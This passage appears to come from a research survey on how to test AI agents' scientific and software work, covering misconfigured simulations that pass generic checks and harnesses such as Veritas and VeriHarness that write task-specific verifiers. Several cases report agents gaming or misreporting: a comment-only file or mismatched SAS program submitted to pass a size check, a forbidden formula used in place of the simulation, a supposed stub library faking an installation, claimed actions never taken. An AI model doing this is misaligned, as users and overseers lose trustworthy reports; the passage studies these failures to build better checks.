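AgentAssay judges correctness separately, with an *evaluator* that receives the input and output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable. If someone writes the drawer requirement into the evaluator, all ten simulations fail. If the evaluator relies on the agent's own success condition, more runs only make the team more confident in the wrong result. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent that must pass at least 85% of the time is passing 90%. The verdict is "inconclusive" after 50 or 100 runs and "pass" after 200. The extra runs make the estimated pass rate more certain,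 but they can't correct a faulty evaluator.

Bhardwaj also proposes that tests with higher coverage should, on average, detect more faults. This is compatible with the example, because a run can reveal a fault only if something recognizes the result as wrong. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that testers of ordinary software must check outputs against the requirements, but that the coverage measurement doesn't depend on the result of that check.

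Consistency between runs can be just as misleading. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. For a task with success rate p, the score is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, just like one that always succeeds. The agent that ignored the drawer in all ten runs would score 1, while one that got it right in nine out of ten would score only 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so the formula works as intended. But a team that sees ten matching simulations can conclude only that the agent is consistent, which doesn't show that it understood the request.

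### Objections

If a task file accurately records what the user wants, a reusable check that reads the file can catch errors that a generic suite would miss. But as the carbon dioxide example showed, such a check is task-specific, and any error in translating the request into the file carries over to the check.

The format of the file can cause such an error. Suppose it has fields for the object, its starting place and its destination, but none for the state of the drawer. Both drawer requests then produce the same file, and a check that reads only the file and the finished work must again treat them alike. Adding a field could separate them, but someone has to know that the field is needed and turn "largely closed" into a number, which HARBOR's request doesn't give. Staats and colleagues allow for this gap by defining the specification as the true requirements, which may differ from any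 written version.

**Physical and logical laws apply to every task.** Tests based on them can be demanding, as the mass-balance and grain-growth checks showed, and can reject work that runs without an error message. But they reject only results that are impossible or implausible under those laws. A cube lying in an open drawer, for example, violates no law of physics. These tests can catch a misconfigured task only if the mistake also leads to a result that the laws forbid.

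A related method, *metamorphic testing*, compares the results of related inputs when nobody knows the correct result for each one. For instance, the simulation should not change if the request lists the cube after the drawer instead of before it. An agent that always ignores the drawer would pass this test. A better test would give the agent both drawer requests and require different success conditions. That could expose the mistake, but whoever writes the test has to know enough about the tasks to see that the two requests call for different conditions.

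**Most failures may be generic.** The argument proves that a generic suite must miss some errors or reject some correct work, but not how often either happens. If an agent produces 200 faulty simulations, of which 190 crash and 10 solve the wrong problem, a suite that detects only crashes has a true negative rate of 95%, which would be good enough for many purposes.

That rate can fall without any change to the suite. If a better agent causes only 10 crashes but still misunderstands 10 requests, the same suite catches half of the faulty simulations. The user is better off, but a larger share of the remaining errors are ones the suite can't detect.

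In robotics, a simple generic check could catch some failures but would miss others. In MJLab, HARBOR's policies did poorly at the drawer task and never succeeded at grasping an object with a robotic hand. Li and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to trouble finding physical settings that kept the robot stable. A generic test that requires a minimum success rate could catch failures like these. In the Nautilus experiment, a check for completion alone would have missed every wrong score that Opus produced without a special harness, though other generic checks might have caught some of them.

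## Misconfigured tasks that passed their checks

Researchers have documented cases in physical simulation, statistics, image analysis and software where faulty work passed its checks. The cases below are sorted by what the checks left out. In some, the agent set up a different problem from the one requested. In others, it set up the right problem but delivered a degraded result or got its answer in a way the task didn't allow.

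### A different problem with valid physics

Taverniers and colleagues planted seven errors, one at a time, in a valid input file for a simulation of carbon dioxide storage. The simulation calculates how fluid flows through rock and how the rock deforms. The harness normally checks the file before the simulator starts, but the researchers turned those checks off to see which errors the simulator and the later physics checks would catch.

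| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Negative stiffness for the rock | The simulator stopped at the start |
| Poisson's ratio of 0.95 (this measures how much a material bulges when squeezed, and 0.5 is the usual upper limit) | The simulator stopped at the start |
| A solver assigned to a region that doesn't exist | The simulator stopped at the start |
| Mineral grains softer than the porous rock they form | The simulator stopped at the start |
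| Porosity of 1.8, meaning that pores fill 180% of the rock | The simulation finished, but the physics checks failed |
| Sealing rock as permeable as the storage rock | The simulation finished and the physics checks passed |
| Negative density for the solid rock | The simulation finished and the physics checks passed |

The negative rock density passed because the physics check for density reads the fluid's density, not the rock's. The check itself worked, and in a separate test the physics checks caught all 15 wrong values or combinations of values that the researchers fed directly to them, with no false alarm on the correct values. A negative density is wrong whatever the request, so a generic check can catch it. One such check normally runs before the simulation, and it does catch this error.

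In carbon dioxide storage, a layer of dense rock above the storage zone keeps the gas from rising. The planted error gave this sealing layer the same permeability as the storage zone, so it was no longer a seal. A range check can't reject that permeability because it is a normal value for rock. The output also matched the correct simulation's over the simulated period. To find the error, a test has to compare each layer's permeability with the request.

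The harness compares permeabilities only loosely. One check passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value, so a correct value in the storage zone could satisfy it even when the seal's value is wrong. Taverniers and colleagues intend the check to catch copying mistakes and wrong units, and they note that it doesn't verify the value in every region.

The injection error described at the start was not planted. The agent's files set the injection rate too high and never stopped the injection, but the mass-balance check passed. At the faster of the two wrong rates, the total injected comes to 12.5 times the requested amount. After finding the error during development, the researchers added checks that the stored mass is within 1% of the requested amount when injection stops and stays almost constant afterward. Five later runs passed both checks.

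Physics checks can also pass an inaccurate solution to the right problem. In another test, the researchers made the first time step a thousand times longer and turned off a numerical safeguard. The simulation finished and passed every physics check. Only a comparison with the original simulation showed that the results differed by up to 8.57%, above the 1% limit.

Taverniers and colleagues then prepared 12 input files that each contradicted one explicit requirement. They chose requirements that the existing checks didn't cover, so all 12 files passed. A language model reviewer found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only 1 of the 12 matching valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. The researchers had required it to approve at least 11 of the valid files, so they left this reviewer out of their main evaluation.

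A solver can also report success on an empty problem. One example is in *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of 146 tasks in which agents operate scientific software by screen, mouse and keyboard. In one task, the agent must calculate the drag on a cylinder in a flowing fluid, then run an *adjoint* calculation, which works out how small changes in shape would affect the drag. It must also report how many iterations the adjoint calculation needs to converge (the right answer is 27).

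GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from OpenAI, didn't select the cylinder's wall in the dialog that defines the drag force. The software therefore calculated a force of 0 newtons, and the adjoint calculation converged after one iteration because there was nothing to solve. This result would pass a generic convergence test. The agent remarked that zero drag wasn't credible, but decided that its setup was correct and reported one iteration. The benchmark's grader found the error by comparing that number with 27. Another model, Kimi K3, also failed to select the wall, but took the zero as a sign of this mistake. It corrected the setting, obtained a drag of about 1,272 newtons and solved the task.

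The numbers from a misconfigured task can also look reasonable. In an astronomy task from the same benchmark, the agent must report the X-ray counts from a quasar inside a circle with a radius of 5 arcseconds. The model MiniMax M3 left out the arcsecond mark, so the software read the radius as 5 pixels and measured about a quarter of the intended area. The agent reported 1,394 counts instead of 1,425, an error of only 2%. The grader rejected the answer because the task allowed a difference of at most 1.5 counts.

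### Settings copied from an example

Simulation software usually comes with tutorials, and agents often start from the one closest to the request. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, list over-trust in these tutorials as one of four ways that engineering-simulation agents fail. The agent copies every setting and misses *boundary conditions* that the request only implies. Boundary conditions specify what happens at the edges of the simulated region, such as whether a wall is heated or fluid can leave. The other three failures are a simulation that diverges or gives wrong results, running out of attempts, and not knowing the solver well enough.

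Suppose a user wants to simulate air in a channel and mentions that the lower wall stands on thick insulation. The closest tutorial has two heated walls. If the agent copies both, the simulation will run, converge and conserve energy, because the tutorial is a valid simulation. But the lower wall will be heated, even though the user described an insulated one.

Shi and Zhang define over-trust in one sentence, without an example, and don't report how often it happened or whether any copied setup passed a check. Their main benchmark, FoamBench, would catch many such errors because its grader compares the velocity and pressure across the whole simulated region with a reference solution. Most of the other benchmarks they examined accept a simulation if it runs to convergence or if a language model judges it acceptable. On FoamBench, the success rate could differ by about 20 percentage points,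 or roughly 22 of the 110 fluid-flow tasks, depending on whether a language model judged the run or the grader made the numerical comparison. That gap includes errors of every kind, not only copied settings.

The agents would do worse without the tutorials. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 89 of the 110 tasks without tutorials and 106 when its instructions required it to read the relevant one. But those instructions also encourage copying by requiring the agent to derive every file from a tutorial and keep any value that the request doesn't explicitly change. If a tutorial sets a special water depth in one area, the agent must keep it even when the request is for "uniform" starting conditions.

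This rule suits FoamBench because the benchmark's designers adapted its tasks from the official tutorials, so when a request leaves out a value, the reference solution probably uses the tutorial's. But a user with a new problem may mean "uniform" literally, and an agent that follows the rule would then set up the wrong task. FoamBench doesn't measure how often that would happen.

*OSWorld-Science* gives counts for a wider group of wrong settings. Twelve models each attempted 14 tasks in OpenFOAM, a fluid simulation program, for a total of 168 runs. In 20 of them, the decisive error was a setting that contradicted the task. In two of those 20, the model had kept a tutorial's numerical tolerances. In others, it used a calculation method that the task ruled out, set a wrong boundary condition, or put a setting in a block that the solver never reads. Five of the 20 simulations diverged, which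 a generic check could catch. The other 15 converged to a different solution.

In one of these runs, the task excluded one variant of the method for estimating velocities between grid cells. Kimi K3 typed the name of the excluded variant, which differs from the permitted one by a single letter. It displayed the file six times in its last 24 steps, but the faulty line was visible only twice, and the agent never questioned it. After the researchers replaced that word, the simulation earned full marks when they ran it again. In eight of the 20 runs, changing a single word or line was enough.

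The agent declared the task finished in 12 of the 20 runs without noticing the wrong setting. Its checks had typically counted the rows in the output or confirmed the shape of the files, but a simulation with a wrong setting produces just as many rows as a correct one. Checks like these did help in two successful runs, where they exposed a nearly empty file, which the agent then repaired.

### A stated tolerance never compared with the result

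An agent can set up and solve the right problem and still deliver a result that doesn't meet the request. One OpenFOAM task requires the flow through a channel, calculated on a coarse and a fine grid, with every value printed to at least eight significant digits. The precision matters because the grader restarts a simulation from the delivered values and tests whether they are already a stable solution.

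GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, wrote a correct setup and solved it on both grids. To export the results, it used a conversion program that prints only six digits, whatever precision the user sets. The agent then rewrote the numbers in a format with room for 12 digits, which couldn't restore the lost digits. It checked the number of lines, the lengths of the arrays and the column headings, and all were correct.

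The agent also ran a check that could have revealed the problem. The task fixes the average velocity at 17.545196537..., and the agent calculated an average of 17.545197572... from its exported values for the coarse grid. The two numbers differ in the eighth significant digit, and the task requires at least that much precision, but the agent didn't compare them that closely. It declared the task finished with 59 of its 100 steps unused.

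The grader counted six digits instead of eight, and its restarted simulation showed that the rounded values were no longer a stable solution. The run scored 0.125 out of 1. The researchers confirmed the cause using a GPT-5.6 Terra run that had reached the same solution. It scored 1 when they exported its results with 12 digits and 0.125 when they exported them with six.

GPT-5.6 Sol avoided this mistake on a similar task because it compared the precision of the converted files with what the task required. The precision was too low, so it read the numbers from the simulator's own 12-digit files instead. It checked the row counts and headings in that run too, so those checks don't explain the different outcomes.

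Measuring the error doesn't help if the agent measures it in the wrong place. In a mapping task from the same benchmark, agents had to align a radar image with an ordinary photograph of the same area. Claude Fable 5.1 chose four matching points, fitted the alignment to them and found an average error of about 2.8 pixels at those points, but the error at 104 independent points was 216 pixels. The distortion varied across the image, so a fit could match four points closely and be far off elsewhere.

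Neither agent had misunderstood the request in a way that would misconfigure the task. The solution to the channel problem was correct until the export. Both cases still needed a task-specific test, because six digits or an error of a few pixels would be good enough for many other requests.

### The right output, obtained in the wrong way

Some tasks restrict how an agent may get its answer. A test that reads only the answer can't enforce such a restriction.

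One task in *OSWorld-Science* gives the agent a finished simulation of heat passing through a square slab and asks it to extract values from the simulation, not calculate them from the known formula. GPT-5.6 Luna used the formula anyway. Its values differed from the simulation's by at most 0.003%, and the grader allowed 0.1%, so the run passed. The researchers discovered the violation when they read the record of the agent's actions.

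The answer was accurate, so the user might not mind. But the task was meant to test whether the agent could operate the simulation software, and this run doesn't show that. The formula also wouldn't help with a shape that has no known solution.

A file check in a statistics task had the same weakness. The agent had to deliver its results and a reusable program that could run the same analysis on other data sets. The grader tested whether the program file contained at least 300 bytes. One agent submitted a 639-byte file containing only comments, which a computer ignores. Another submitted what looked like a program for the statistics package SAS, but that agent had calculated the numbers with a Python library. Both files passed the size check. The researchers recommend that graders run the submitted program or examine what it does.

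Faults can also remain in the small programs, called tools, that an agent writes and keeps for later tasks. A tool might, for example, decode an unusual file format. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) studied agents that write such tools in *Beyond Task Completion*. The usual test, which they call *verification*, checks whether the agent's answer to the current task is right. They contrast it with *conformance*, which means that the tool also works on other inputs of the same kind.

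To measure conformance, the researchers saved 222 tools that agents had written with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran each one on inputs the agent had never seen, usually five or six. The tools ran without crashing, but 215 gave no correct answers. Tools that the researchers had written by hand scored 100% on all 16 sets of inputs, so the tests could be passed.

The experiment shows that the checks during the session gave no warning about the tools, because they scored only the answers. An agent may therefore keep a faulty tool that works on the first input and use it again on an input where it fails. The experiment does not show that 97% of the tools behind correct answers were faulty. In the runs that produced the tools, agents completed only 31% to 34% of the tasks that had a reliable check, so many of the tools probably came from failed tasks.

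### A precondition that only appears to be met

Some tasks require an agent to install software or fix an error before it can start. The agent can pass a check on this preparation without preparing properly.

Installing a software project from its repository is a common example. The project usually depends on third-party libraries, and one of these may fail to install. An agent could then create an empty library with the same name. A check that only loads the library would pass, and the project might start. The fault would appear only when the project called a function that the real library provides. If the fake library included that function and always returned the same plausible value, the fault would stay hidden for longer. To detect the substitution, a test would have to check where the library came from or call one of its functions with an input whose correct result is known.

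Agents can do something similar without intending to deceive. While Taverniers and colleagues were developing their harness, the simulator gave warnings about scheduled events in an input file. A rewrite of the whole file removed the warnings, but it also removed the event that made the solver run. A check for those warnings would have passed, even though the simulator exited without calculating a single time step. The researchers now restrict repairs and compare each repaired file with the earlier one, so that a repair can't delete required parts.

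In another case, a task in *OSWorld-Science* required an extension for QuPath, a program for analyzing microscope images. Claude Opus 5 downloaded the extension and copied it into a folder where it guessed QuPath would look. A test for the file in that folder would have passed, but QuPath had not registered the extension, and its menu showed no new entry. The agent restarted QuPath nine times and ran out of steps without delivering anything. GPT-6 Astra installed the extension through QuPath itself, confirmed that the new menu entry was there, and solved the task in 31 steps.

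Checking the menu doesn't depend on what the user wants to do with the extension, so a developer could reuse that check for every task that needs the extension. A better generic test could therefore catch some false preconditions, but not the missing seal or the wrong injection rate, which are errors only in relation to what the user asked for.

### What the studies show about frequency

These cases show that wrong work can pass demanding checks, as expected from the argument about generic suites. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

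Two of the seven errors planted in the carbon dioxide simulation passed, but this fraction doesn't show how often physics checks miss errors, because the researchers chose the errors and had turned off the earlier checks. With a different selection, none or all seven could have passed. All 12 contradictory files passed because the researchers had picked contradictions that the checks didn't cover. Shi and Zhang give no count for over-trust in tutorials. The tools that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested were not planted, but they came from a single model and covered few kinds of task.

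*OSWorld-Science* comes closest to measuring frequency because it classifies 1,530 runs by outcome rather than selecting interesting failures. The agent earned full marks in 402 runs and delivered a well-formed result with wrong content in another 400. Most of the remaining runs delivered no answer, and 33 produced an invalid file. If a generic test had accepted every well-formed result, about half of those would have been wrong or incomplete.

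That proportion wouldn't hold in everyday use. The benchmark's designers chose many of the tasks for their difficulty, and some of the 12 models struggled even to click in the right place. The 400 wrong results also include misread numbers and unfinished work as well as misconfigured tasks.

In 15 of 168 OpenFOAM runs (9%), the simulation converged to a different solution because a setting contradicted the task. The rate varied by model. Claude Fable 5.1 solved all 14 tasks. The weakest models often failed before they had a simulation that ran, so they had fewer chances to make this kind of error. Each model attempted each task only once, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

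In most of these cases, a check that took its pass condition from the request would have caught the error. But even a test written for one task covers only the requirements its author thought to include. In August 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, a review of code written by an AI agent. Code that had passed human-written tests for its task still needed about 26 minutes of repair on average before it was fit to use. Tests of what a program does don't usually check whether the code is documented or easy to maintain.

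## How an agent writes a test for the task at hand

A task-specific test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a result is correct, but an agent with a new request has no answer key. If it writes the test before anyone attempts the task, it also has no candidate solutions to try the test on. It must work out what a correct result would look like from whatever else it can observe.

### Where the oracle can come from

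The systems described below use five sources of information about correct results:

- **The instruction.** HARBOR's request says that the drawer must be largely closed, so a test can fail any simulation that counts an open drawer as success.
- **The starting state.** A test can compare a database before and after the agent's work, and fail a candidate that changed the wrong booking. If the task requires a change, the untouched starting state is also a known wrong answer.
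- **Domain rules.** An airline's policy limits free baggage even when the customer's request doesn't mention the limit.
- **An independent recomputation.** If a report gives total expenses, a test can add up the source figures again and compare.
- **Disagreement between attempts.** If one agent reports revenue of 100 million and another reports 120 million, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't reveal which, but it shows where to look for evidence.

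None of these gives the agent every correct answer. A recomputed total is reliable only if the agent chooses the right formula, and a domain rule helps only if it applies to the case.

### How Veritas writes a verifier

Veritas, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a harness for writing verifiers. It adds a list of the available evidence, a library of domain rules and a set of writing principles to an existing coding agent, OpenCode. The agent writes the verifier and doesn't attempt the task itself.

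The agent sees the task statement and the starting files or database, but not a reference solution, the benchmark's official tests or any candidate. The code that generates verifiers is separate from the code that scores them, so the agent can't see the official verdicts. The task statement can still include more than a user would say. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, it includes the task author's note on what the task is meant to test.

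The agent also receives a contract that specifies which file to write and how the file will run. For τ²-bench, the file must contain a function that takes the conversation, the database before the conversation and the database after it. For command-line tasks, the file must be a script that runs in the environment the candidate leaves behind.

**The list of evidence** comes first in the agent's instructions. It names everything the verifier will be able to read, and every check must rely on something in it. The verifier runs after the agent has written it and on different evidence, but a coding agent tends to assume that the verifier will have access to whatever the agent can see while writing. If nothing in the list can show whether a candidate meets a requirement, the agent must leave that requirement unchecked rather than invent a criterion for it.

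The library contains 19,603 rules from finance, law, banking and airline operations. The agent searches it like a set of folders, picks the rules that apply to the task, and labels each check with the identifier of the rule it came from. The agent uses the library only for checks on what a candidate did or said, so the library is available only when the verifier can read the conversation.

**The nine writing principles** are the same for every task. In shortened form, they tell the agent to:

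1. work out the expected result from the task, not from a remembered solution
2. check the results the task requires, not the details of how a candidate achieved them
3. fail a candidate that does nothing, does only part of the task or merely claims success
4. pass a correct candidate even if its wording, order or format is unexpected
5. never write a verifier that always gives the same verdict or hides a failed check
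6. stay off the network and not look for official answers
7. always deliver a verifier, and make it cope with missing or malformed data
8. use the weakest comparison that still separates correct work from wrong work
9. confirm before finishing that the file is in the right place, loads and contains the required function.

The principle about weak comparisons addresses errors like the one in the earlier drawer example, where the verifier required the drawer to be completely shut.

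The harness then gives the test **a trial run**. For a bug-fixing task, it runs the new tests on the unrepaired program, where at least one should fail. For a command-line task, it runs the verifier in the task's own environment. If the verifier crashes or passes work known to be wrong, the agent receives the error and can rewrite the verifier once. The harness keeps the new version only if it passes the same trial. For τ²-bench, the trial checks only that the file exists and loads.

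The trial can show that a verifier is too lenient, but not that it rejects correct work, because no correct candidate exists yet. Only the writing principles guard against the second error.

### Why the database outranks the conversation

Veritas's verifiers rely on the database where it can show whether a candidate met a requirement, because an agent can claim to have taken an action it never took. Zhang and colleagues added this rule after seeing verifiers pass candidates whose conversations contradicted the database.

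In one banking task, a customer asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent must verify her identity, check her transactions, tell her she qualifies, and leave her application for a new card in the database. To make a wrong candidate, the researchers took a successful run and removed the call that records the identity check and the call's result. The customer still gives her date of birth in the conversation, but the database has no record that the agent verified her identity.

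OpenCode without the three additions wrote a verifier that accepted either a database record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer supplied them. That verifier passed an incorrect candidate, while Veritas's verifier required the record and failed the same candidate, in agreement with the official verdict.

The conversation in this case was accurate as far as it went, since the customer did give her details. But an agent can claim in a conversation to have done something it hasn't, while it can change the database only by carrying out the action. Looking up a customer's transactions doesn't change the database, so Veritas's verifier checked the record of the agent's tool calls for that step.

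### Rules, recomputation and guessing

Another customer, a silver member of an airline's loyalty program, wants a basic-economy ticket and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. The policy gives her one free bag, but the agent writing the verifier can't see the policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looked at existing basic-economy bookings, found that none included a bag, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags. The verifier rejected a correct booking because Claude Code had inferred the airline's baggage limit from what other travelers chose.

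With Veritas's three additions, Claude Code found a rule that gives silver members two free bags in ordinary economy. It guessed that basic economy would allow one fewer, and took the customer's request as a sign that she had some allowance. Its verifier correctly required one bag. The library showed that the allowance depends on membership, but the number was still partly a guess. The airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark, so the library would not have helped with an airline whose rules nobody had collected.

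Recomputation worked better in a task where the candidate must write a program that locates damage in a 40 cm square metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The verifier's author has signals only from a healthy plate, so it has no damaged plate with a known answer. Plain OpenCode's verifier ran the program on the healthy signals and checked that the answer was a point on the plate, so a placeholder that always returned the center passed.

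Veritas's verifier made its own test cases with known answers by choosing three points and altering the signals on the paths that passed near each one to imitate damage. It required the program to locate each point to within 3 cm. The placeholder failed because every point was 5.7 cm from the center, and the reference solution passed.

Sometimes no such method is available. In a protein task, a candidate must predict, from 11 labeled examples, which positions in six sequences carry an unnamed feature. Qwen Code, another coding agent, wrote a verifier that fitted a rule to the examples and required candidates to match the rule's predictions. The rule was wrong, so the verifier rejected the reference solution. Veritas, using the same model, checked only the format and whether each predicted position contained cysteine, the amino acid at every labeled position in the examples.

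Veritas correctly judged all seven candidates for this task, but the wrong ones had missing or damaged answer files. A well-formed answer that listed the wrong cysteines would probably have passed. Declining to guess avoids a false rejection here but leaves the main question unchecked.

### Agreement with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

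κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of candidates on which the two verdicts match, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the new verifier passes a share p_V of candidates and the official one passes p_L, then

p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V) × (1 − p_L)

In the earlier example of ten drawer simulations, six were correct. The task-specific verifier passed four of those and failed the other six simulations, so its verdict was right for eight of the ten. Its p_V is 0.4 and p_L is 0.6, so p_e is 0.48 and kappa is 0.32 ÷ 0.52 = 0.62. The generic suite passed nine simulations and was right about seven, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always returns the same verdict.

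Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong in their main score, so a harness can't improve that score by skipping hard tasks. They compared Veritas with seven harnesses that received only the contract. All eight used the same model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and each got the trial run with one repair.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Veritas | Best plain harness | Plain OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
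| τ²-bench | Customer service | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 (Claude Code) | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 (pi) | 0.68 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 (Codex) | 0.34 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 (OpenCode) | 0.47 |

Some low scores reflect missing verifiers more than bad ones. On Terminal-Bench, the harness pi had the best agreement, 0.67, on the candidates it judged, but it returned no verdict on 67 of the 189 candidates, which lowered its score to 0.05.

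Veritas left seven of those candidates without a verdict, and most of its errors were false rejections. It accepted 45% of the reference solutions, and rejected 97% of the candidates that did nothing and 89% of those with cut or corrupted work. The false rejections are consistent with the weakness of the trial run, which includes no correct candidate.

On τ²-bench, removing the writing principles lowered Veritas's score the most, from 0.79 to 0.25. The score fell well below plain OpenCode's because the agent used its extra information to add checks that rejected correct work. Removing the library lowered the score to 0.47, and removing the list of evidence lowered it to 0.73.

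The three additions did not always help. They raised Claude Code's Terminal-Bench score from 0.24 to 0.59, largely because it now delivered verifiers it had previously failed to deliver, but they slightly lowered its scores on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own harness, Codex, did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where a comparison was available. With the other two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas was ahead on all four benchmarks.

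Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once. When they repeated the plain Claude Code run on τ²-bench, its score changed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead over the best plain harness on any of the four benchmarks. So chance could explain any one of those leads, though it is less likely to explain why Veritas came first on all four. Variation of that size also can't explain Veritas's gain of 0.22 over plain OpenCode on τ²-bench. However, the researchers developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, so Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, which they added afterward, are a fairer test.

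The candidates were also mostly artificial. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, they were the official repair, an empty repair, and the official repair with one of its added lines removed. A real agent's mistakes may be harder to recognize, so agreement could be lower in practice.

The official verdicts can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues dropped 57 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks they examined because the official verifier couldn't reliably distinguish correct from incorrect work. If the official verifier wrongly passes any remaining candidate, a stricter verifier loses points for correctly rejecting it.

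### Tests drawn from several attempts

Veritas writes its test before any attempt exists. If a model can attempt the task several times, a harness can also compare the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used this approach to choose among short programs. A language model writes many solutions to a programming problem, and the same model writes many tests, each with an input and an expected output. CodeT runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is

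number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass

CodeT then picks any solution from the group with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the problem "return the square of a number". Suppose that two solutions multiply the number by itself and a third wrongly doubles it. These programs and the five tests below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the paper's example.

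| Test | The two squaring programs | The doubling program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gives 9 | Pass | Fail |
| 0 gives 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 gives 4 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 gives 6 | Fail | Pass |
| 1 gives 2 | Fail | Pass |
| **Score** | **2 × 3 = 6** | **1 × 4 = 4** |

Two of the generated tests are wrong, and the doubling program passes more tests than either squaring program. CodeT still chooses correctly because the model wrote two squaring programs and only one doubling program. If the model had written the doubling program twice and the squaring program once, doubling would have scored 8 and squaring 3, and CodeT would have chosen the wrong program. Chen and colleagues assume that incorrect solutions are usually diverse, so two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance.

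With the strongest model tested, CodeT raised the share of problems solved with one chosen program per problem from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, but only from 0.7% to 2.1% on a set of competition problems.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline, with up to 500 generated tests for each short problem but at most 100 for longer ones, where writing tests takes more resources. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts CodeT's use of agreement between solutions and tests to tell valid generated tests from invalid ones.

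CodeT needs a program that it can run on many inputs. A financial report or a legal memo has no such inputs, but several attempts at it will still agree on some points and differ on others. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, use those points to decide what to check. (They are a different team from the one that built Veritas.) They split each attempt into claims, such as a figure or the reading of a contract clause, and measure disagreement about a claim by its entropy:

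H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of attempts that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. H is zero when every attempt gives the same answer.

Suppose a user asks for a company's revenue in 2025 according to its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million US dollars and a third gives 120 million US dollars. The two amounts have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so H for the amount is 0.64 with natural logarithms. H for the currency is zero because all three attempts agree on it.

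VeriHarness then uses the same model in three separate roles:

1. A *disagreement resolver* looks for evidence that would settle the disputed amount. It finds that the two attempts with 100 million used a draft, and that the final report gives 120 million.
2. A *consensus challenger* looks for evidence against the points on which all attempts agree. It reads the source's metadata and finds that the amounts are in euros.
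3. An *adjudicator* reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt to build on and corrects it. The delivered answer is 120 million euros.

A majority vote would have given 100 million dollars, which is wrong in both amount and currency. No attempt contained the right answer, so choosing among them could not have produced it.

Zhang and colleagues compared ten attempts per task by Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks in banking, law and consulting. Of the claims on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. For claims on which the attempts disagreed, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

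They then tested VeriHarness with two models on five benchmarks of office work, spreadsheets and code. The table gives average scores across all five.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| An agent with the same files and tools chooses an attempt and corrects it | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness chooses an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness chooses an attempt and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
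| The benchmark's grader picks the best of the ten attempts | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full method gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Opus. An agent gained a little over half as much when it had the same access to evidence but not the separate roles or VeriHarness's written checking procedures. The large gap between the full method and the last row means that VeriHarness often failed to identify the best attempt.

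Both kinds of checking contributed. With Opus, the resolver alone brought the average to 54.3 and the challenger alone to 52.6. The challenger's job is harder because there is no alternative to test when the answer is unanimous. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, it never rejected a correct unanimous claim, but it missed some errors. In about 70% of the shared errors it upheld, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

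Checking and choosing cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, not including the ten attempts. The corrections raised the cost further.

### Rubrics that state what would refute them

A finding from one attempt can also improve the test for the next. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an Actor agent attempts the task and an Evaluator agent, using the same model, inspects the results with tools. The system makes six attempts over three rounds and revises both agents' instructions as it goes, without seeing the benchmark's scores. A revised Evaluator must examine the same candidates as the current one, and replaces it only if a reviewer prefers the revised Evaluator's report regardless of which report comes first.

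The Evaluator works from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Each criterion says what to observe and what would count against it. In one customer-support task, the Actor had to merge duplicate tickets and report only the items it had acted on. The system developed this criterion, given here in shortened form:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Criterion** | The delivered messages and records follow the instruction to list only items acted on |
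| **Verification plan** | Read the message that the candidate actually sent and compare it with the instruction |
| **Falsifier** | The message names or explains an item that the candidate skipped or didn't act on |
| **Unknown rule** | If it is unclear whether the instruction covers this message, describe both readings and don't assume a violation |

In the second round, the Evaluator compared two attempts by their effects on the tickets and found no important difference. In the third, it read the messages and found that one mentioned issues the Actor had left untouched. The system switched to the other attempt, which passed the official check. Both new attempts in that round failed, so the improved test helped by identifying a successful attempt the system already had.

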